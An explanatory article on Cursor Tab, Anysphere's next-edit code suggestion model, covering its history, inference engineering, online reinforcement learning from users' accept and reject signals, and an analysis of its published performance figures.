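# Cursor Tab: Anysphere's next-edit model and its training by online reinforcement learning

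## What is Cursor Tab, and how does it predict the next edit?

Cursor Tab, or Tab for short, is the autocomplete feature of Cursor, a code editor built around AI models. As a programmer works, a language model predicts the next change to the code and Cursor displays it. The programmer can accept the change by pressing the Tab key. Anysphere, the company that makes Cursor, trains the model partly on which suggestions users accept and reject.

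Michael Truell started Anysphere with three co-founders from MIT: Sualeh Asif, Aman Sanger and Arvid Lunnemark. Their earlier ideas included an AI email client and a design tool for mechanical engineers, according to *Cursor + SpaceXAI* (Wang, Bornstein and Casado, 2026), an admiring account from a venture firm that invested in the company. Cursor is a modified copy of VS Code, Microsoft's editor. In an October 2024 interview, published as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, Truell said they chose this approach because a plugin has little control over the editor that hosts it, and they expected AI to change how people write software. Tab relies heavily on control over the editor, because it deletes text and moves the cursor as well as adding text.

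### From completion to next-edit prediction

Ordinary code completion inserts text at the cursor. GitHub Copilot, which all four of Anysphere's founders used, launched in beta in 2021 and worked this way. When a programmer began a line, Copilot suggested the rest of it and sometimes another line or two. This suits new code, but programmers spend much of their time changing existing code, and a tool that can only insert text at the cursor cannot remove a wrong line or fix one further down the file.

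Next-edit prediction widens the output. The model predicts a diff, meaning a set of lines to remove and lines to put in their place, along with where in the code the change belongs. Take a short Python function:

```python
def total(price, qty):
    if qty < 0:
        raise ValueError("qty is negative")
    # eighteen lines that work out discounts
    return price * qty
```

Suppose the programmer changes `qty` in the first line to `quantity`. The cursor is now just after the new name, where a completion model has nothing useful to add, but the function is broken because later lines still use the old name. A next-edit model has the recent change among its inputs, so Tab can show the two lines of the check with the new name filled in. One press of the key accepts them, a second moves the cursor to the `return` line, where Tab shows the remaining replacement, and a third accepts that. Editors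 have long had a rename command that makes most of these changes by rule, though it usually doesn't change the wording of the error message. The model's advantage is greater where no rule exists, for instance when a programmer adds a currency to the function's inputs and then has to convert the price somewhere below.

According to Cursor's help page *Tab completion*, the model bases its suggestions on recent edits, the surrounding code and errors found by a linter (a program that flags likely mistakes). It can change several lines at once and add missing import statements. When a change in one file calls for a change in another, a small "portal" window at the bottom of the editor lets the user jump to the other file. Users can accept a suggestion whole or word by word. They reject it by pressing Escape or continuing to type, so a rejection may not be deliberate.

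Deletions also posed a display problem that plain completion did not. Asif told Fridman that Cursor first struck through the code to be deleted, as Google Docs does, and found this very distracting. The team then tried red highlighting, followed by a blue tint that hinted at a suggestion, which the user could see by holding down the Option key on a Mac. Nobody found that intuitive. By October 2024 the editor showed such changes in a box beside the code. Lunnemark thought such displays worked well for small edits but became hard to review when a change was large or spanned several files. He called this the verification problem.

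### The case for skipping keystrokes

Cursor Tab is meant to take over the typing that remains after a programmer has decided on a change. Asif described these edits as having "zero entropy" because they add no new information.

Entropy here has its ordinary meaning from information theory. An event of probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, and the entropy of a situation is the average of that quantity over everything that might happen next:

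$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If, after the renaming above, there is a 98% chance that the programmer will update the `return` line in the obvious way, the update carries about 0.03 bits of information. Making it by hand still requires moving the cursor down the file and typing several keystrokes. A programmer who has just opened an empty function might do any of eight equally likely things. That choice carries three bits, and no model can recover them from the code, because only the programmer knows what they intend to write.

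As evidence that edits of the first sort are common, Sanger said he believed language models need fewer bits per byte to predict code than ordinary prose. That would make much code highly predictable, and he expected changes to existing code to be even more so. He gave no figures. The argument is sound for edits whose purpose is settled, but the model has only indirect evidence of that purpose, and suggesting an edit with a 60% chance of being right will often interrupt the programmer. Anysphere later trained the model on acceptances to address how confident it should be before Tab shows anything.

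The founders wanted Tab to do much more than rename variables. Asif recalled an internal competition over "how many Tabs can we make someone press", and said that when the next edit is obviously 18 lines down, the editor should just go there. Lunnemark thought that the most general version of Tab would predict the next action of any kind, such as running a terminal command or going to the definition of a type so that the programmer could judge a suggestion before accepting it. Truell said that the next five minutes of a programmer's work can sometimes be predicted from the last few.

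### Making the model fast enough

Sanger said Tab needs a small model because a suggestion is useless if it arrives after the programmer has typed the same thing. He added that, in evaluations of the task, a small model trained for this one job did better than the frontier models of the time. Tab's requests are unusual in having very long inputs and very short outputs, and the rest of the engineering he described follows from this.

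A language model processes its prompt in parallel, a stage called prefill, and then produces its answer one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. Tab's prompts contain a lot of the user's code, while the edit itself may be only a dozen tokens long, so most of the arithmetic happens in prefill. Anysphere therefore chose a sparse model called a mixture of experts. Many of its layers contain several alternative blocks of weights, known as experts, and a small routing network selects a few of them for each token. The arithmetic per token depends almost entirely on how many weights are in use, not on the total. If a quarter of the weights are active, a prompt of 10,000 tokens takes roughly a quarter of the arithmetic it would take in a conventional model of the same size, excluding the arithmetic for relating the tokens to one another. Sanger considered the switch a breakthrough that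 substantially improved performance on longer inputs.

Even if one prefill takes little computation, running one at every keystroke takes a lot. Sanger warned that this would slow the suggestions and overload the company's graphics processors. The remedy is to reuse the key-value cache. For every token it reads, the model computes vectors, called keys and values, that it uses again when processing later tokens. Those vectors depend only on the token itself and on what came before it. So when two successive prompts begin with the same 9,950 tokens and differ only in the last 50, the server can keep the stored vectors for the shared part and compute 50 new sets. If the difference falls near the start, the server must recompute almost everything. Sanger said only that Cursor designs its prompts to be "caching aware", but the arithmetic suggests putting text that rarely changes at the front and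 the line under the cursor close to the end.

Speculative edits speed up the output. They adapt speculative decoding, a general technique that exploits a quirk of the hardware: when the bottleneck is moving weights out of memory, a model can check a run of proposed tokens in about the time it takes to produce one. Normally a second, much smaller model proposes the run. For code edits Anysphere saw that a better draft was already to hand, namely the code as it stood before the edit. The procedure goes like this:

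1. The server feeds a chunk of the original code to the model as a draft of its output.
2. The model computes, for all positions in the chunk at once, which token it would itself have produced. Wherever it agrees with the draft, the text stands.
3. At the first disagreement, the model generates its own tokens one by one. This is the actual edit.
4. Once enough of the new tokens match the original code again, the server goes back to feeding in chunks.

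Rewriting a passage of $n$ tokens one token at a time takes $n$ passes through the model. Using chunks of $k$ tokens takes about $(n-d)/k + d$ passes, where $d$ is the number of tokens the model has to write itself. For a passage of 400 tokens with 15 to write and chunks of 50, that is about 23 passes instead of 400. If the model always picks its most probable token, both methods produce the same text.

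Sanger named speculative edits and the sparse model as two important pieces of what made Tab good and fast. But he explained speculative edits in detail only later in the conversation, when discussing Apply, a separate Cursor model that merges a rough proposal from a chat into a file. Apply rewrites long stretches of mostly unchanged code, where the formula gives its largest gains. A Tab suggestion that touches a single line has much less unchanged code to skip. Sanger did not say how much of Tab's speed came from each technique.

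### From Copilot++ to Tab

Cursor's *New models, Copilot++ beta*, the release note for version 0.15, introduced the feature as Copilot++, an "add-on" to a competitor's product, Copilot. It suggested diffs around the cursor based on recent edits. Because the model was expensive to run, only paying users could have it, and the company told them not to expect too much yet. The note is undated, but the beta came before version 0.16, which was released on 15 November 2023. An update between the two versions, recorded in Cursor's *Changelog*, let users accept several suggestions in a row, an early form of the repeated pressing of Tab that the founders later talked about. In version 0.16, according to Cursor's *Copilot++ improvements and VS Code 1.84.2* (2023), the model began to take linter errors into account, and a suggestion no longer disappeared if the user typed a letter and deleted it.

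Within a few more versions, Copilot++ had begun to replace the autocomplete plugins it supplemented. Cursor's *Copilot++, @ previews, AI Review* reported that, "surprisingly", many of the company's staff now enjoyed using it with no other autocomplete plugin installed. The *Cursor* page on Product Hunt, a site where companies present new products, lists a public launch on 29 February 2024 under the slogan "Autocomplete redesigned to predict your next edit". Version 0.30 then roughly doubled Copilot++'s speed with a new model and faster inference, by Cursor's account.

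At first, the jumps to the next location were less prominent than the edits. Cursor turned on cursor prediction for everyone in version 0.35, with a new interface. The name changed in version 0.39, whose notes refer to "Cursor Tab (previously called Copilot++)", and the founders were routinely using the new name by the Fridman interview in October 2024. Version 0.40 introduced another model, which Cursor described as smarter and more aware of context, and a trial feature that automatically imported missing symbols in TypeScript files.

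In November 2024 Anysphere bought Supermaven, the maker of a rival completion tool. Wang and colleagues credit the purchase with perfecting Cursor's completion model, a strong claim for which they give no measurements. Anysphere released another model, Fusion, in January 2025. Supermaven's founder, Jacob Jackson, joined through the purchase and is the first author of the September 2025 post in which Cursor explained how it trains Tab.

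Competitors have developed similar features. Windsurf, another AI code editor, says its Tab feature has grown from simple autocomplete into an engine for suggesting diffs and navigating code. In September 2026, GitHub added jumps between files to Copilot's next edit suggestions in JetBrains editors (GitHub, 2026).

### Tab's place in late 2026

Most of the attention in AI programming has since moved to agents, which take an instruction and carry out a whole task, editing files and running commands as they go. According to daily.dev's summary of a post by Cursor's chief executive, users of its agents now outnumber users of Tab by two to one. The ratio doesn't show whether fewer people use Tab than before, since agents may have grown faster and one person can use both. Jordan Topoleski, Cursor's chief operating officer, told Wang and colleagues that Tab had made developers 5 to 10% more productive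 and that agents had raised the gain to around 35%, but these are rough estimates with no method given.

Some customers worried about the shift. In a thread on the company's forum titled *Cursor going full vibe coding but hope Tab will still get some love*, one user said they had paid $20 a month mainly for Tab. A reply, evidently from Cursor's staff, said Tab was "still a key part of Cursor" and that work on it continued alongside work on the agents.

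SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, absorbed his AI firm xAI early in 2026 and secured an option to buy Anysphere in April. The purchase closed on 14 August 2026 at a valuation of $60 billion, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *Cursor更名Grok Build*, 2026). When the deal closed, Cursor said it had gone from completing "the next few lines of code" to building AI teammates.

On 30 November SpaceX retired the Cursor name and turned the desktop application into Grok Build. The biggest visible change was a rewritten window for managing agents, which no longer depends on VS Code's internals. Tab is part of the editor, and *Cursor Is Now Grok Build as SpaceX Retires the $60B Code Editor's Name* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company promises everything in the editor will keep working as before.

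## How does Anysphere train Tab on what users accept and reject?

Tab's model runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which by September 2025 came to more than 400 million requests a day. Most of what is publicly known about how Anysphere learns from users' responses comes from *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, a short post published that month by three of its staff, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by letting it act, scoring the outcomes and making the better-scoring actions more likely. Anysphere's version is online, meaning that the scores come from live users of the newest version of the model, and Anysphere releases a retrained version to them several times a day.

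### Learning when to show nothing

The post begins with the problem of noisy suggestions. Tab's accept rate is the fraction of displayed suggestions that users accept. When it is low, programmers must keep reading and dismissing wrong edits, which breaks their concentration.

A more capable model solves only part of this problem. In the earlier example of the empty function, even the best possible prediction is right only one time in eight. Jackson and colleagues argue that Tab should suggest nothing in such situations. The model therefore has to learn what the next edit is likely to be and whether it is likely enough to justify an interruption. Recorded edits are poor training data for learning when to interrupt, because a record of someone's work always contains a next edit.

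### Filters, reward models and Cursor's choice

The simplest remedy is to leave the main model unchanged and put a small one in front of it, as GitHub Copilot did in 2022. In *copilot internals*, Thakkar took apart the Copilot extension's code and found a "contextual filter score", which a logistic regression computed from 11 features. These included the programming language, whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, the time between such decisions, and the last character before the cursor. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. An opening parenthesis before the cursor had a weight of 0.932 and a closing one had a weight of −0.999, so the odds were about seven times higher with the opening one, everything else being equal. Copilot showed no suggestion if the score was below 15%. Nobody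 outside GitHub knew what the score was trained to predict, but Jackson and colleagues' best guess is that it was the chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

They describe Copilot as skipping the suggestion when the score was low. In the code Thakkar examined, the extension never sent the request to the main model, which saves a lot of computation. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) set a target of 10 milliseconds for running its own filter, when generating a completion took 300 to 400. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), a study of JetBrains' editors, found that users accepted about 30% of the completions they saw, and concluded that a perfect filter could in theory remove two-thirds of the requests without making completion any worse for users. But a filter that runs first can't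 use the main model's output, so some designs add a second stage that checks the finished completion. According to de Moor and colleagues, one built for Copilot could hide 53% of completions, 91% of which users would have rejected.

In 2024, Augment, another maker of AI coding tools, instead used a reward model, a separate network that scores completions (Dong, 2024, *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*). The company trained the reward model on records of how developers changed their code, then trained its completion model to get higher scores. A reward model can score completions that no developer has seen, so training doesn't need live users, but any errors in the reward model carry over into training. Dong reports a gain on Augment's internal benchmark about as large as the gain from doubling the model's size. The post also compares the gain to that from adding training data,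 but gives the amount as ten times as much in one place and twice as much in another.

Anysphere considered a filter viable but wanted to use what the Tab model had already learned about code, which is far more than 11 features can capture. It therefore trains the Tab model itself to avoid bad suggestions. This training can also improve the edits, whereas a filter can only hide them. However, the full model must run on each request before Tab can decide to show nothing.

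### A reward with a threshold built in

In reinforcement learning terms, the Tab model is a policy, a rule that gives every possible action a probability in every situation. Its actions are showing a particular suggestion or showing none. A reward is the number assigned to an action once its outcome is known, and Anysphere trains the model to raise its average reward.

Suppose Anysphere wants Tab to show an edit only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. Jackson and colleagues give a reward that produces this behaviour: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when Tab shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing the edit is

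$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is above 0.25. Out of 100 suggestions with $p = 0.40$, users accept 40, which earns 30 points, and reject 60, which costs 15. The average is +0.15, better than the zero for silence. With $p = 0.10$, ten acceptances earn 7.5 points and ninety rejections cost 22.5, for an average of −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing.

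The same construction works for any threshold $t$. Give $1-t$ for an acceptance and $-t$ for a rejection, and the expected reward becomes

$$(1-t)\,p - t\,(1-p) = p - t$$

The threshold effectively sets how heavily the reward penalizes interrupting someone with a suggestion they reject. At $t = 0.25$, one acceptance makes up for three rejections, and at $t = 0.10$, it makes up for nine. This method doesn't need a separate estimate of $p$. Jackson and colleagues presume that the model learns during training to represent $p$ internally, or at least whether $p$ exceeds the threshold.

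Anysphere says the resulting policy "targets a particular accept rate", which is slightly imprecise. The threshold is the minimum chance of acceptance for each suggestion shown, while the accept rate is an average over all of them. If the chances of acceptance for the suggestions shown were spread evenly between 25% and 95%, the accept rate would be 60%.

The best threshold for showing a suggestion depends on the programmer. GitHub found that some Copilot users wanted fewer suggestions and others wanted more, and that no single default suited them all. *Tune GitHub Copilot Inline Suggestions with Configurable Eagerness* (Steenhoek and Abdullaev, 2026) describes GitHub's solution, a single model trained to follow a low, medium or high eagerness setting that the user chooses. The reward in Cursor's post uses the same threshold for all users.

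Anysphere's production reward, which the company has not published, is more complicated. It also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to show more suggestions. The jumps matter because accepting one edit can lead to another. For example, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance loses 0.05 on average under the simple reward. If accepting it leads to a second edit that the user will accept 90% of the time, the second has an expected reward of 0.65, and the pair has an expected reward of $0.20 \times (0.75 + 0.65) - 0.80 \times 0.25 = 0.08$. A model that scored each suggestion separately would not show the first edit.

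### From rewards to changes in the model

A reward says how well an action turned out. Training also needs to know how to adjust the model's weights, of which there may be billions, so that good outcomes become more frequent. The obstacle is that the reward depends on a person's decision, and there is no formula for how that decision would change with the weights. Policy gradient methods get around this with a result called the policy gradient theorem. For a single decision it reads

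$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

The symbols have these meanings for Tab:

- $\theta$ is the full set of the model's weights.
- $s$ is the state, meaning the user's code and whatever else the model receives with a request.
- $a$ is the action, a suggestion or none.
- $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$.
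- $R(s,a)$ is the reward, and $J(\theta)$ is the average reward the model earns.
- $\nabla_\theta$ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights to increase a quantity fastest.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the states that users bring and the actions the model takes in them.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training language models, uses one step of calculus to derive the gradient of the average reward. In a given state, the average reward is the sum over all actions of $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,R(s,a)$, and only the probabilities depend on the weights. The gradient of a probability equals the probability multiplied by the gradient of its logarithm. Substituting this turns the gradient of the sum into an average over actions, weighted by how often the model takes them, which a company can estimate by recording the model's actions and their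 rewards.

Everything inside the brackets is then available. The user's response determines $R$, and standard software computes the gradient of the logarithm, which for a language model is a sum over the tokens of its output. A positive reward changes the weights to make the same action more likely in similar situations, and a negative reward makes it less likely.

The simplest case has one edit and one adjustable number, $x$, which sets the probability $q$ of showing the edit through an S-shaped logistic curve. The gradient with respect to $x$ is $q(1-q)(p-t)$. If $p = 0.40$, $t = 0.25$ and the model shows the edit half the time, the gradient is about +0.04, so training raises $q$. If $p$ is 0.10 instead, the gradient is about −0.04, so training lowers $q$.

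The formula also explains why the policy must be somewhat random. If the model shows a good edit only 1% of the time, the gradient shrinks to about 0.0015, roughly a twenty-fifth of its earlier size, and at 0% it disappears. Showing nothing always gives a reward of zero, whether or not the user would have welcomed a suggestion, so a model that has stopped making suggestions in some kind of situation gets no feedback that would lead it to start again. Sampling actions according to their probabilities means the model still tries some of these suggestions, though users will occasionally see an edit that it rates below its best. How much randomness Anysphere allows is unknown.

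### Why new versions go out every two hours

The average in the theorem is over actions taken by the model being trained. Data that meets this condition is called on-policy. Once an update changes the weights, the responses already collected are no longer on-policy, because they were collected with the previous version of the model.

If the old version showed edit A 90% of the time and edit B 10% in some situation, and an update reverses those figures, most of the old records will be about an edit the new version rarely shows. Lambert describes a standard correction that weights each record by the ratio of the new probability to the old. Each record of B would then count nine times, so a few careless rejections could distort the next update. PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, therefore limits the ratio's influence, which allows several updates from one batch of data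 if the model doesn't change much. But reweighting can't reveal how users would respond to an edit the old version never showed.

Developers of most language models can easily get new samples by running the latest version on stored prompts and having software grade the answers. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes this sort of training. The model generated eight responses for each task, and fixed rules and a language model were used together to mark each one as a pass or a fail. The Copilot model, like Tab, learned to return nothing when no edit was wanted, but no user had to see its mistakes during training. Anysphere uses programmers as the graders, so it can get on-policy data only by having them use the new model.

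Anysphere trains Tab in a loop. It deploys a checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights, and records what the checkpoint suggests and whether users accept it. It then trains the model on those records to produce a new checkpoint, which it deploys in the same way. In September 2025, releasing a checkpoint and collecting enough responses for the next update took between an hour and a half and two hours, which would allow 12 to 16 rounds a day if the loop ran continuously. Jackson and colleagues thought each round could become much shorter.

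Tab handles enough requests to make this practical. Its 400 million a day average 25 to 33 million per round, though many produce no suggestion and privacy settings rule out others. Training needs large numbers because one response is weak evidence. For edits with a 26% chance of acceptance, just above the example's 25% threshold, the average reward is 0.01, but each individual reward is either 0.75 or −0.25. Measuring that average to within 0.01 either way would take about 7,700 such suggestions. Anysphere made the model it trained with this method the default. That model showed 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher accept rate.

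### What Anysphere has not disclosed

The post explains the method but not in enough detail to reproduce it. It doesn't state the model's size or the exact algorithm. "Policy gradient" refers to a family of algorithms that differ in how they reduce noise and limit large updates. One common technique is to subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, from each reward. Lambert shows that this reduces noise without changing the gradient on average. Microsoft's teams could compute a baseline for each task from the model's eight responses to it. A Tab user normally reacts to one suggestion at a time, so Anysphere would have to get a baseline another way if it uses one.

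What counts as a rejection is also unknown, and the definition affects what the model learns. *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an imitation of Cursor's method for ordinary code completion, built by the developers of RLinf, an open-source framework for reinforcement learning. Their editor plugin reports a rejection if the user makes some other edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. Suppose that 22% of users accept a certain kind of long suggestion within 10 seconds and another 8% accept it after reading it more carefully. With a 25% threshold and RLinf's rule, the suggestion's average reward is −0.03, and the model learns to stop showing it. Without the time limit, the same users' choices give an average reward of +0.05, and the model learns to show it more.

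RLinf's developers didn't have enough live users to test their rule on people, so they had a language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, score completions from 0 to 10. A model with 1.5 billion weights improved from 4.5 to 6.9 on 1,000 test samples, overtaking one with 32 billion, which scored 6.5. The experiment is evidence that the training system works when the scores come from a consistent judge, but programmers' responses are noisier because they may reject a completion simply because they're busy.

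Even when the rule for recording a rejection is clear, its meaning is ambiguous. De Moor and colleagues point out that the suggestion may have been bad, or the user may not have wanted one at that moment. Microsoft's teams count suggestions that users explicitly dismiss separately from those they ignore. They found that dismissals per user fell by 22% when the editor stopped repeating suggestions that users had ignored, with no change to the model. Some dismissals therefore reflect how the editor displays suggestions rather than how good the model is. Anysphere has not said whether Tab's reward treats pressing Escape the same as ignoring a suggestion and continuing to type.

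The post also doesn't describe any checks on a checkpoint before users receive it. For its agent model Composer, which has a similar loop of about five hours, Cursor's *real time rl for composer* says the company first runs each checkpoint through a set of evaluations. Anysphere may do the same for Tab. Before replacing a Copilot model, Microsoft's teams compare the new model with the old one on randomly chosen users for at least five days. Anysphere cannot do this for each Tab checkpoint and still update several times a day. The post doesn't specify whether each checkpoint goes to every user at once or to a fraction of them.

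### Whose data goes into training

Anysphere's right to train on a user's work depends on a setting called Privacy Mode. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on customer data when the setting is on. When it is off, Cursor may store and use code, prompts and "editor actions" to train its models. Editor actions would naturally include accepting or rejecting a suggestion. The company revised the page in September 2026, but the *Change record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents, found no change in Cursor's own use of data. The privacy policy dated 11 October 2026, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026), rules out training on users' inputs or on suggestions, with exceptions that include material flagged for security review and explicit user consent.

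According to Cursor's help page *Privacy and data*, Privacy Mode is on by default for team members, and administrators can prevent them from turning it off. The people whose responses train Tab therefore probably include a larger share of individual programmers, and a smaller share of employees at companies with strict rules about their code, than Tab's users as a whole. If these two groups differ in the code they write or how readily they accept an edit, the threshold Tab learns will suit the individual programmers better, though both groups use the same model.

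## How much did Tab improve, and what do the published figures show?

Anysphere has published its most detailed performance figures for two Tab models. For the first, Fusion, it mainly described what the model could predict that its predecessor could not. For the September 2025 model, trained in the loop described above, it reported how many suggestions the model made and how often users accepted them.

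### Fusion's harder and longer edits

Cursor announced Fusion on 13 January 2025 in a post called "A new Tab model". According to a summary on Plushcap, a site that catalogues company blogs, Fusion correctly predicted over 25% more difficult edits per line than the previous model, and its suggested changes were more than ten times as long. *Cursor’s Fusion Tab Model*, on joshuaberkowitz.us, reports that server latency fell 45%, from 475 to 260 milliseconds. The context window, the amount of text the model can take into account, grew from 5,500 to 13,000 tokens. Achieving both is a substantial engineering gain, because longer prompts normally slow a model down.

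The figure for difficult edits is harder to interpret. It presumably means that if the old model got eight hard edits right for every 1,000 lines of code, Fusion got ten. Neither summary defines a difficult edit or gives the starting number. The measure also doesn't count mistakes, so a model could score higher by attempting more hard edits, even if it also interrupted people with more wrong ones. The summaries seem to differ on length too. joshuaberkowitz.us describes what Fusion "can propose", which sounds like a higher limit, while Plushcap describes the suggestions themselves as longer. A higher limit would be weak evidence that the typical suggestion got longer.

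Some users did not find Fusion faster. In the forum thread *Upgraded to 0.45.9, where is the Fusion Model*, one user thought it had higher latency than the old model. The editor's logs often recorded 300 to 600 milliseconds before the first token, though the user said they had no precise way to measure the delay. Cursor's staff replied that latency could rise when demand was high. The company's figure covers only the time on its servers, and this user was asking about servers closer to Asia, so both accounts may be accurate. Staff also conceded that they may have announced Fusion's better understanding of whole codebases too early.

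Version 0.50 of the editor brought another new Tab model, so the model that Anysphere replaced in September may not have been Fusion. Asif called the 0.50 model an order of magnitude better at jumps, but he didn't say how the company had measured that.

### Fewer suggestions, about as many acceptances

On 12 September 2025 Cursor announced that its newest Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher accept rate. The 28% is most likely a relative gain (for example, from 30% to 38.4%) rather than a gain of 28 percentage points (from 30% to 58%), since the accompanying graph plots "percentage improvement".

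If both models had the same opportunities to suggest something, the change in the number of accepted suggestions is

$$0.79 \times 1.28 = 1.011$$

or a rise of about 1%. Because Anysphere rounded both percentages, the true value could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.2%. Users were therefore accepting almost exactly as many suggestions as before.

Rejections fell much more, but by how much depends on the old accept rate, which Anysphere has not published. The table shows results for three possible rates, starting from 100 suggestions by the old model. The last column uses the example reward from the company's post, 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection.

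| Old accept rate | New accept rate | Accepted | Rejected | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6% | 20 → 20.2 | 80 → 58.8 | −5.0 → 0.5 |
| 30% | 38.4% | 30 → 30.3 | 70 → 48.7 | 5.0 → 10.6 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 50 → 50.6 | 50 → 28.4 | 25.0 → 30.8 |

The new model's main benefit to users was fewer interruptions. If programmers accepted 30% of the old model's suggestions, then for every 100 it showed, the new model shows 79. Programmers still accept about 30 but dismiss about 49 instead of 70. The total reward, which equals the number of acceptances minus a quarter of the number of suggestions shown, roughly doubles. Showing 21 fewer suggestions contributes 5.25 points of that gain, and the extra acceptances contribute only 0.34. The doubling is partly due to the low starting rate. At an old rate of 50%, a gain of similar size increases the total by only 23%.

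### Better predictions or better silence

The published figures, including the 28%, could arise even if the model became no better at working out what programmers want to do.

Suppose Anysphere had kept the old model, with exactly the same edits, and added a perfect filter that hid 21 of the 70 suggestions users were going to reject. Users would still accept 30, now out of 79, for an accept rate of 38.0%. The relative gain is

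$$\frac{1}{0.79} - 1 = 26.6\%$$

whatever the old accept rate was. This is the most that hiding suggestions could achieve on its own, and it falls just short of the reported 28%. In the example, the gap between them amounts to a third of one accepted suggestion.

Real filters also hide some suggestions that users would have accepted. The Copilot filter mentioned earlier, which Mozannar and colleagues built, was right about 91% of the completions it hid. At that precision, hiding 21 suggestions would have lost Tab about two acceptances and raised its accept rate by 19%. Better edits would then have to supply roughly two more acceptances to reach the reported figure. If Tab had hidden suggestions at random, the accept rate would not have changed, and the whole gain would have to come from better edits. So if the comparison was fair, the model got better at choosing edits, at choosing when to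 show them, or at both, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

Separate tests could settle the question. In *NES*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) describe a next-edit tool that the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group built for its own programmers. For each of four programming languages, they tested it on 500 cases where the code should be changed and 500 where it should be left alone. Reinforcement learning raised the share of edits that exactly matched the developer's own from 24.6% to 27.7%, but correct decisions to leave the code alone fell from 88.5% to 86.3%. The model that predicts the next edit's location showed a similar pattern, with a larger drop in correct decisions to leave the code alone, from 89.4% to 81.6%. Ant Group accepted the trade-off because it thought programmers needed edits more often than they needed the code left alone.

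Its reward came from matching recorded edits, while Anysphere's penalises suggestions that live users reject, so there is no reason to expect Tab to have changed in the same way. But the example shows that a model's skill at editing and its skill at withholding suggestions can change in opposite directions during the same training, which a single accept rate would hide.

### What the September comparison leaves open

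Jackson and colleagues give no sample size or margin of error, but random error was probably small. If Tab showed a suggestion for only 1% of its 400 million daily requests, one day would provide 4 million suggestions. The standard error on a 30% accept rate would then be about 0.02 percentage points, or somewhat more because many suggestions go to the same person.

How the company compared the two models matters more. It may have run both at the same time on randomly chosen users, or compared the periods before and after the switch. In a before-and-after comparison, a new group of users or a change in the editor would also affect the measured difference. Microsoft's teams cut dismissals per user by 22% by changing only the editor, so effects of this size need not come from the model.

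Counting suggestions also treats a one-character change the same as a ten-line change. If the average accepted suggestion had become a quarter shorter, programmers would be getting 24% less code from Tab even though they accepted 1% more suggestions. Anysphere's production reward takes size into account, which may have prevented this, but the company didn't report the lengths of suggestions or how much of the accepted code users kept.

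Cursor doesn't seem to have published comparable figures since. In *Is autocomplete (Tab) being developed or planned further?*, a user asked whether work on Tab had stopped after September 2025. A Cursor employee replied that the company was still improving Tab's predictions, latency and training but didn't write a post about every step.

### Comparisons with other tools

*Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test of Cursor and introduces a rival next-edit tool called TRACE. When the latest edit looks like part of a familiar pattern, such as a rename, TRACE uses the editor's rule-based tools to find the other places that need changing. Otherwise it relies on language models.

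The researchers report an acceptance rate 6.15% higher than Cursor's. This too is a relative difference, since the rates were 25.71% and Cursor's 24.22%, a gap of 1.5 percentage points. The test used a simulated programmer instead of real users and replayed 500 commits (saved sets of changes) from open-source projects. Each replay started with the commit's first edit already made. A suggestion counted as accepted if it was in the right place and its text matched what the original programmer had written. The simulated programmer then made the real edit, and the process continued until the commit was complete.

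Several features of the test make it a poor measure of Tab:

- The researchers used version 0.46 of Cursor, which is older than the September 2025 model, and had to operate it by hand.
- When Tab suggested nothing, they asked Cursor's chat feature for suggestions, so the 24.22% belongs to Tab and chat together.
- TRACE received a description of the intended change at every step. Tab had to infer the purpose from the edits.
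- There was always another edit to make, so the test could not reward Tab for staying silent at the right moment, which is what Anysphere later trained it to do.

The 1.5-point gap is also small. The 500 commits contained 3,211 edits, leaving about 2,700 to predict after the first in each. If those are independent trials, the standard error on the difference between two tools is about 1.2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. Liu and colleagues describe the tools as on a par. They found a much clearer difference in where the accepted edits were, with 38.46% of TRACE's in a different file from the previous edit, compared with 8.82% of Cursor's.

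Their user study had similar results. They divided 24 computer science students into three groups, which used TRACE, Cursor or an older research tool called CoEdPilot. Each student reproduced the edits from three real commits, starting from a detailed description and the first edit. On a task with eight edits across five files, students averaged 3.7 minutes with TRACE and 16.1 with Cursor. On one with nine edits in two files, they averaged 9.7 minutes with TRACE and 16.6 with Cursor. Cursor users were faster on the task with five edits in a single file, averaging 3.5 minutes against 4.9 for TRACE users.

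All three differences were statistically significant, but each group had only eight people. The Cursor group could also use chat, which was slow at rewriting several files, so their times reflect the whole editor, not just Tab. Still, the results suggest that in early 2025 Cursor was good at making a series of edits within one file and poor at finding related code elsewhere. If the model in version 0.50 improved jumps as much as Asif said, that weakness may have since lessened.

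The session recordings suggest that acceptance can be a misleading measure of these tools. After a few correct predictions, nearly all the participants, whatever their experience, became less careful about what they accepted. When their code then failed its tests, they spent a long time going back over earlier decisions.

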